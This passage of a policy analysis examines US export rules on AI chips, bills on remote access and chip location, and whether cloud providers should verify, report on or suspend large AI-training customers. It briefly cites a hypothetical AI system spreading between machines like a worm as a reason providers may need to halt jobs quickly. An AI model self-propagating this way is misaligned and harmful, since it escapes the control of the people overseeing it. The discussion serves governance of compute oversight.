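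The report is a condition of the exemption, so an exporter that does not file has shipped the chips without a licence it needed. This gives the exporter good reason to file and to keep proof. Filing also makes the sale quicker, whereas a company under an ordinary reporting duty may see filing as a burden with no benefit.

Sellers know how many chips they shipped and to whom, but they don't run the data centre, so they are a poor source on who uses the chips afterwards. The exemption also covers only the licence for these five countries. If the Microsoft data centre supplied 759 H100s to a Chinese developer, it would still need a licence under section 744.24, like any other data centre.

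The table shows how the 2024 programme and the November rule combine the different duties.

| Requirement | Who carries it out | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Half-yearly list of chips, customers and their use (2024) | Approved operator | Reporting |
| Site visits and review of records (2024) | US officials | Verification of the provider by the state |
| Keeping out forbidden users (2024) | Approved operator | Verifying and enforcing |
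| Due diligence on customers' owners (2026) | Data centre, chip exporter or foreign chip factory | Verifying |
| Licence to supply more than 12,000,000 TPP to a company from an embargoed country or Macau (2026) | Exporter or operator | Reporting in advance, then enforcing if the bureau refuses |
| Report on chips for American companies in the five countries (2026) | Exporter | Reporting |
| Restricting future chip exports to an operator that breaks the rule (2026) | US government | Enforcement against the provider |

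The bureau may also act against countries that tolerate evasion. It lists import restrictions and tighter chip licensing as possible consequences, and it could blacklist foreign companies that take part in the evasion. A government in Southeast Asia therefore has its own reason to check what local data centres are doing.

### Early reactions

Morrison Foerster accepts that the bureau has been tightening its controls since 2022, but says that parts of the rule were unexpected and will greatly affect a broad set of industries. It also says the bureau made "contestable" statements about whether data centres that already served Chinese companies were acting legally. The history supports these doubts, because operators had two official opinions that renting out computing power was not an export, and the May 2026 guidance did not require bona fide operators to stop existing uses as long as they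 otherwise followed the export rules.

Companies can comment until January 19, 2027, about a month before the deadline for existing services. Morrison Foerster suggests that they address the threshold and how the bureau adds up computing power. For example, a data centre with ten Chinese customers that each rent 400 H100s needs to know whether the limit applies to each customer or to all ten together.

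Singapore's government was reviewing the rule the day after its release, according to *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (EconoTimes, 2026). *US chip crackdown drags Southeast Asia, Brazil into AI fight* (Gibson, 2026) reported that the chief executive of deVere Group, a financial adviser, warned AI investors to watch American policy as closely as company earnings. These first responses came before anyone could know how many licences the bureau would grant.

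### Bills on remote access and chip location

The November rule applies to cloud services indirectly, through the chips. The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit power over the services themselves. The House of Representatives passed it on January 12, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). The Senate then referred it to its banking committee, the latest step recorded in *Remote Access Security Act* on Congress.wiki, an unofficial guide to legislation. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* lists two Republicans and two Democrats as backers of the Senate version.

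The House bill would let the department control a foreign person's use of American technology over a network if that use could pose a "serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, as Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act* explains. This power could extend to chips inside the United States, which the November rule does not appear to cover. The bill would also strengthen the department's position if a company argued in court that renting out computing power is not an export.

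Under the bill, providers would not have to check anyone until the department wrote regulations. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (Wise, 2026) nevertheless advises companies to prepare for closer customer checks and records of individual transactions. In *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the think tank IAPS supports the bill but argues that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly and should cover more services.

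The Chip Security Act, which members of both chambers introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have a location-verification mechanism before export. It would also require exporters to tell the Commerce Department if they learned that a chip had gone to the wrong place or user. A location check could reveal that somebody had smuggled chips from Malaysia to China, but not that a Chinese company was renting chips that stayed in Malaysia.

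## Should compute providers do more than report?

The November 2026 export rule requires some foreign data centres to check who owns a customer and to turn the customer away if the US government refuses a licence. On December 8, 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, urged Congress to put similar duties on American cloud providers. He called for a law that would make them vet customers who build AI on their machines and flag suspicious activity, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Microsoft head urges Congress to mandate US AI safety testing laws*.

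In July 2023 Microsoft (2023) promised to support wider know-your-customer rules, and two months later its president, Brad Smith (2023), told a Senate committee that AI developers should have to know "their customer, their cloud, and their content". Microsoft's white paper *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) is more specific. It proposes that providers find out who is obtaining enough computing power for a leading model, who ultimately controls that access, and whether later activity points to evasion or serious misuse. According to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait*, the checks would be modelled on anti-money-laundering rules and continue after the customer gained access.

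The case for going beyond reports rests on four premises:

1. Developers' own reports may be false or missing.
2. Providers hold evidence that does not come from the developer.
3. Checking that evidence costs little beside the harm it could prevent.
4. Nobody else can check as well.
5. Therefore, providers should verify what their largest customers say and, in some cases, cut them off.

### Would developers misreport?

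Nobody knows how often a developer would lie to a government about a training run. American companies answered one compulsory survey about training runs, in 2024, and officials had no technical way to check the answers. Tax evasion is arguably a poor guide to how honest developers would be, because a builder can hide cash without accomplices, while a large developer would have to keep many employees quiet.

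But the premise holds even if no developer lies. A developer can sincerely believe that its run fell below the threshold because it didn't count the inference compute it used in reinforcement learning, and one that officials have never heard of might send no report.

Giella (2026) reports in *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves* that executives at Microsoft, which both develops models and rents out machines, warned that the AI sector "will not save itself". Smith praised Anthropic's voluntary waiting period and OpenAI's support for new safety standards, but called such steps insufficient.

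### Is the provider's evidence independent?

A provider takes its chip-hour totals from its own meters, so a developer cannot falsify them without the provider's help. But the provider may want to help. Epoch AI estimates that just over half of the computing power five leading developers use is on machines their own companies own. Much of the rest comes from providers that have invested in the developer, as Amazon and Google have in Anthropic. Even a provider with no stake in a developer wants to keep it as a customer.

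Suppose a provider owns 15% of a developer and hosts the run in the earlier example, on 50,000 H100s for 90 days. At the rent reported for Colossus 1, the contract is worth about $850 million. Under the Commerce Department's January 2024 draft, the civil penalty could reach twice the value of the transaction, or $1.7 billion. If hiding the run made the developer worth $2 billion more, the provider's share would be $300 million. The provider would gain on average from a false report unless the chance of discovery exceeded about 18% ($300 million ÷ $1.7 billion). The threat of prison would deter some executives even if discovery were much less likely, but without routine inspections the chance of discovery could be very low.

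Heim and colleagues suggest limiting the partnerships that create the strongest incentives to collude, through competition law if necessary. They point out that many industries restrict how platform owners may trade on their own platforms. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into AI partnerships in January 2024, out of concern for competition rather than honest reporting.

A good reply to this objection is that Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell models that compete with their tenants' models, so they also have a motive to expose a rival. A false report from the provider would put it, as well as the developer, at risk of prosecution. Reports from a provider with a stake in the developer are therefore still useful. But such a provider is a much worse choice as the verifier, because officials would see only its conclusion and not the figures behind it. When the provider and the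 developer are one company, premise 2 is false.

### What would checking cost, and what would it prevent?

The direct cost of an identity check is trivial at this scale. A $4,500 review, the top of the range that banks report, is about 0.0005% of the rent for the 50,000-chip run. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition objected that the Commerce Department had allowed each cloud provider only 330 hours a year, citing a 2022 survey by the company Fenergo in which 97% of global banks had between 500 and 3,000 people working on customer checks. But most of those banks carried out thousands of reviews a month, while a provider might have a few dozen customers large enough to matter.

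Monitoring what those customers do would cost more. Suppose it cost ten large providers $20 million a year each, and a dangerous model trained in secret would do $50 billion of damage. The duty would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of that damage by 0.4 percentage points ($200 million ÷ $50 billion). Supporters find a reduction of that size plausible and critics doubt it, but neither side has measured it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly advised the government to consider the scale of the problem of Chinese companies using foreign clouds, as well as the costs and benefits of new rules.

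Critics also expect customers to evade identity checks. The US-China Business Council (USCBC 2024) argued that this would be easy. The coalition cited a warning that the market in stolen identities would grow to meet attackers' demand, which could leave honest users less safe. This is a serious worry for cheap servers, but an impostor renting a cluster of tens of thousands of chips would also need a convincing company and hundreds of millions of dollars.

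The remaining costs fall on people other than the provider, and they are harder to price.

### Would customers move abroad?

In its 2024 comments, the coalition predicted that American rules would send customers to foreign competitors, which could charge less because they didn't have to pay for checks. It thought companies with sensitive ownership records would be especially likely to leave. Some would end up with providers that were easier to hack or more exposed to pressure from a foreign government, which would defeat the purpose of the rules. BSA, a software trade association, feared a similar disadvantage against European and Asian firms and wanted the rules to exclude companies that sell software or software platforms over the internet. Egan and Heim share part of the concern. They opposed a complete ban on Chinese customers partly because those customers would turn to other suppliers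 or build their own computing capacity, and the United States would lose business and influence.

The largest customers cannot move easily. A run of 10²⁶ operations in 90 days needs about 38,000 H100s in one place, and few providers have that many available. An honest developer would be unlikely to change countries to avoid a $4,500 review, but it might do so to avoid a provider that could inspect its work or halt a run partway through. A dishonest developer would have even more reason to leave. The risk of relocation therefore grows as the duties become stricter. Once a customer has left, its old provider can no longer report even its chip-hours, so a government that demanded too much could end up with less information than a simple reporting rule would provide.

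International agreement is the obvious remedy. Microsoft proposes a common baseline for identity checks, monitoring and record keeping, so that customers cannot exploit differences between countries. Heim and colleagues think their scheme would succeed only if many countries adopted it. A quicker method would be to make the duty a condition of buying the chips. Egan and Heim recount that in 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft's AI work, wanted the United States to sell its most advanced chips only to buyers that agreed to minimum standards. The November export rule uses that leverage, but only against Chinese and other restricted customers. It would not stop an American or European developer from moving to a foreign data centre.

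### Would the largest clouds gain?

A compliance programme costs about the same to set up whether a provider has ten customers or ten thousand. The coalition estimated that it would cost a small company more than $1 million, which Amazon Web Services takes in about every three minutes. Interconnected favoured bank-style rules for clouds but warned that they would make the biggest companies bigger and leave less room for newcomers. It called this regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they bind, and was not surprised that Microsoft and OpenAI had promoted the idea. It admitted it had no good solution.

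Microsoft's 2026 plan drew the same criticism. Endicott (2026), in *Microsoft doesn't follow the AI safety rules it just pitched to Congress*, wrote that the company seemed to be making it harder for smaller rivals to catch up. Microsoft also has a subtler commercial interest. It wants to exempt open-weight models, which anyone can download, from government testing, according to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*. Smith presents customer checks at cloud providers as an extra safeguard for these models. But the models also bring cloud providers business, because companies that download them need somewhere to run them (The News International, *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers*, 2026). None of this makes the proposal wrong, but Congress should hear from somebody other than Microsoft about how to draft it.

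Heim and colleagues expect little effect on competition, because their scheme would cover only providers that can host the largest workloads. Their expectation is reasonable if the threshold is high. At $30,000 a chip, 38,000 H100s cost about $1.1 billion, and a $1 million compliance programme adds less than 0.1%. At the November rule's threshold of 759 H100s, the chips cost about $23 million and the same programme adds more than 4%, a noticeable increase for a small cloud company. Microsoft suggests that large providers share their tools with smaller ones, which would lower the cost but leave the small companies dependent on a competitor's software.

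Overlapping laws are another burden. SIIA (2024), a software industry association, complained that cloud companies already faced several sets of rules, some very new, and that duplicate rules would hurt American firms abroad. A legislature could reduce this burden by letting companies use one filing for several agencies.

### Would customers' secrets leak?

USCBC said that customers regard the information needed for an AI report as confidential and proprietary. They have two different leaks to fear.

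A compute provider may compete with its own customer, as Amazon, Google and Microsoft do with Anthropic. Reporting from billing records gives the provider no new information, but a duty to find out what the chips are doing gives its staff a legal reason to study a competitor's methods. The law could require those staff to work separately from the provider's own AI teams, and hardware that proves specific facts about a computing job without revealing the rest may eventually help. For now, the customer would mostly have to trust the provider to maintain that separation.

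The government may also misuse or lose the information it receives. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that oversight could make American providers less attractive to foreign public bodies, which may not want the US government to know what they are computing. USCBC also told the Commerce Department that the Stored Communications Act bars cloud companies from disclosing customer records without legal process unless an exception applies, and that none did. If that reading is right, a department's regulation might not be enough to require disclosure, but Congress could write a new exception.

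### Can nobody else check as well?

Premise 4 is true if it means that nobody else can collect the evidence as cheaply. The provider controls the building, the network and the power supply at all times, whereas an inspector is there only during visits.

The coalition doubted that infrastructure companies had the staff to judge the evidence. The largest cloud providers do, because they develop AI themselves, but so the most competent judges also have the worst conflicts of interest. A state inspector has no shares in the developer and can examine Google's use of its own chips as readily as a customer's.

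The state may not have enough inspectors. Investigators never open most of the cash reports that banks file, and the US tax agency followed up only 17% of the mismatches it found in employers' returns for one year. Smith concedes that agencies may lack skilled staff, move slowly and fall under the influence of the companies they oversee. He proposes more public money, objective regulators and review by the courts. He also urged the government to hire more AI safety experts, though he was thinking of testing models rather than inspecting clusters.

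The Bureau of Industry and Security receives the licence applications and has to apply the November rule, but it did not write the rule. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen that happen before. This might reflect politics more than a shortage of staff.

The agency can be small if providers have to send it only well-defined reports about large jobs. In the earlier example of 10,000 jobs, software that misjudged 5% of them flagged 518. If an official spent a week on each, the work would occupy about 11 people for a year. When the provider screened the jobs by size first, the software flagged 23, which one person could handle in six months.

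Heim and colleagues would place a central authority for AI risk in the Commerce Department, near the officials who control chip exports. They also note that the emergency law behind the 2021 and 2023 orders covers only foreign customers, and that the Defense Production Act does not set up continuous checks on American ones. A duty to verify American customers would therefore need a new law. KBY Technologies relays a report that President Trump would probably veto even a bipartisan AI bill.

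A shortage of inspectors makes handing the checking to providers more attractive, but it also leaves fewer people to notice if the providers do it badly.

### From checking to cutting off

Even if all four premises were true, they would support only the first half of the conclusion, that a provider may be able to find out that a customer has broken a rule. To show that the provider should punish the customer, the argument also needs the premise that the provider is entitled to make that decision.

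The argument for having providers do more than report is that they can stop a job within minutes, whereas a court order may take days. Some harms would occur before then. Heim and colleagues give the example of an AI system that spreads from machine to machine like a computer worm. Providers already suspend customers who breach their terms of service, and Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could add safety conditions to those terms without any new law.

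That would leave the customer with little protection, because the provider would write the rule, investigate the breach and impose the penalty. One example of such a rule is Musk's claimed right to "reclaim the compute", which came with no mention of an appeal. A developer that loses 50,000 chips may not find another provider with enough to spare, whereas a bank customer who loses an account can usually find another bank. At the rent reported for Colossus 1, mistakenly suspending the whole site would waste about $42 million of capacity a day.

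Providers would also probably suspend too many customers if the law fined them for missing a violation but not for suspending an innocent customer. They would mainly suspend small customers, because a provider loses almost nothing by cutting off a start-up, while SpaceX would lose $1.25 billion a month if it cut off Anthropic. The developers most able to train a dangerous model would therefore be the least likely to be suspended.

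These problems have practical answers. The provider could be allowed to pause a job for a short, fixed time, which only a government order could extend. Developers save copies of a model during training, so a pause delays the work without destroying it. Heim and colleagues want formal rules on when a developer may have large-scale access, a clear division of roles between companies and officials, and a process for appeal and correction. Microsoft would give the power to the government, which would first demand information, tests and safeguards, and could restrict access to computing power if those failed. The provider would only carry out the order, which the customer could challenge in court.

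### Other ways to divide the work

There are options besides reporting and full policing by providers. The arrangements below differ mainly in who checks the developer's account against other evidence.

| Arrangement | Who makes the comparison | What officials receive | Value for in-house computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports only | Officials | Totals for every large customer | Low, because one company files both reports |
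| Records, with reports on reasonable suspicion | The provider | Only the cases that the provider doubts | Low, because the company would have to suspect itself |
| Government inspectors | Inspectors on site | Whatever they have the power to demand | High |
| Independent auditors | The auditor | The auditor's findings | High, if the company does not choose the auditor |
| Licensing of providers | Whoever the licence names | Whatever the licence requires | High, if the licence demands outside checks |

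**Reports only.** A provider that reports total usage for every customer above a threshold accuses no one and needs no special skill. Officials can compare the total with the developer's own figure, and if a known provider sends nothing, they can ask why. Lu recommended in 2025 that the law require only usage and transaction data, largely because compelled inspection of customers' work might be unconstitutional. But even when the totals match, officials can't tell from them what the chips were doing.

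**Reports on reasonable suspicion.** Heim and colleagues suggest a middle course in which the provider would keep records and check them against the rules, but send them to the government only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. In the earlier example, the provider would not report a developer that had properly declared its run on 50,000 H100s, but it would report one that had declared several small runs if it found all the chips working on a single job. This would keep honest customers' secrets from the government and give officials a short list of cases worth reading.

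Microsoft's call to vet customers and flag suspicious activity comes close to this arrangement. People who distrust government collection of data may prefer a stricter one. The Cato Institute argues for replacing bank reports with warrants. If the same rule applied to computing, a provider would keep its logs until an official had grounds to ask for them.

But the middle course leaves the crucial comparison to the provider, like an employer who checks workers' tax returns and tells the tax office only about those that look dishonest. A provider that shared in the developer's profits could claim to find nothing suspicious, and officials could not tell its silence from that of an honest provider with honest customers. Heim and colleagues seem aware of these limits, since they also say that regulators may want automatic reports of large training runs. The two kinds of report fit together well,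 with threshold reports covering the few largest customers and suspicion reports covering signs of evasion among the rest.

**Government inspectors.** Inspectors answer to the public and the courts, and they are the only option here that doesn't require a private company to act against its own interests. Microsoft supports compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release, and the SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Both proposals concern models, and extending them to clusters would require engineers who can read network and power data. Technology companies would pay those engineers far more than the government would.

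**Independent auditors.** An audit firm could hire those engineers and serve several countries. In 2026, Avellar and Grunewald proposed audits of cloud providers' computing totals, and Microsoft wants qualified outsiders to assess models alongside companies and governments. The Gujarat experiment is the best reason both to take auditors seriously and not to let providers choose and pay them.

**Licensing of providers.** Through a licence, the state can make any of the other arrangements a condition of doing business, and can also require providers to be independent of large customers. Heim and colleagues compare this to the licences for operators of critical infrastructure, and suggest that access to the latest chips could be used as leverage instead. In 2023 Microsoft supported licences for developing highly capable models, and Smith now compares the agency he wants to the US agency that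 approves new medicines.

The weak point of licensing is the penalty, because no government is likely to revoke the licence of a company whose cloud also runs the country's banks. The licence should therefore cover only large AI clusters and allow penalties short of closure. Licensing is also the arrangement most likely to keep new companies out of the market.

Constantin reports that Smith told CNBC that by 2029 or 2030, the computing power for the most advanced AI might belong in a national laboratory instead of at a company such as Microsoft or Anthropic. This more drastic step would remove the private intermediary and its conflicts of interest, but it would also leave the state checking itself.

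### Disagreements about facts and about values

Better evidence would narrow some of these disputes. A trial on working clusters could measure how often monitoring software flags the wrong customer. The first year of compulsory reports from both sides would show how often their figures differ, and whether any large customers had left the country. Small providers' accounts would show what compliance costs them.

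Other disputes would remain even if everyone had perfect information. Suppose everyone agreed that, every ten years, a system of provider checks would stop one dangerous training run and wrongly halt three honest developers for a week each, at a cost of about $290 million per developer. Someone who thinks mainly about the victims of the dangerous model would accept that tradeoff, but someone who thinks a company should never lose its livelihood on a competitor's suspicion would reject it, and might prefer slower, more expensive inspectors who caught less. People also differ over whether they would rather have Amazon or the government know what a developer is building.
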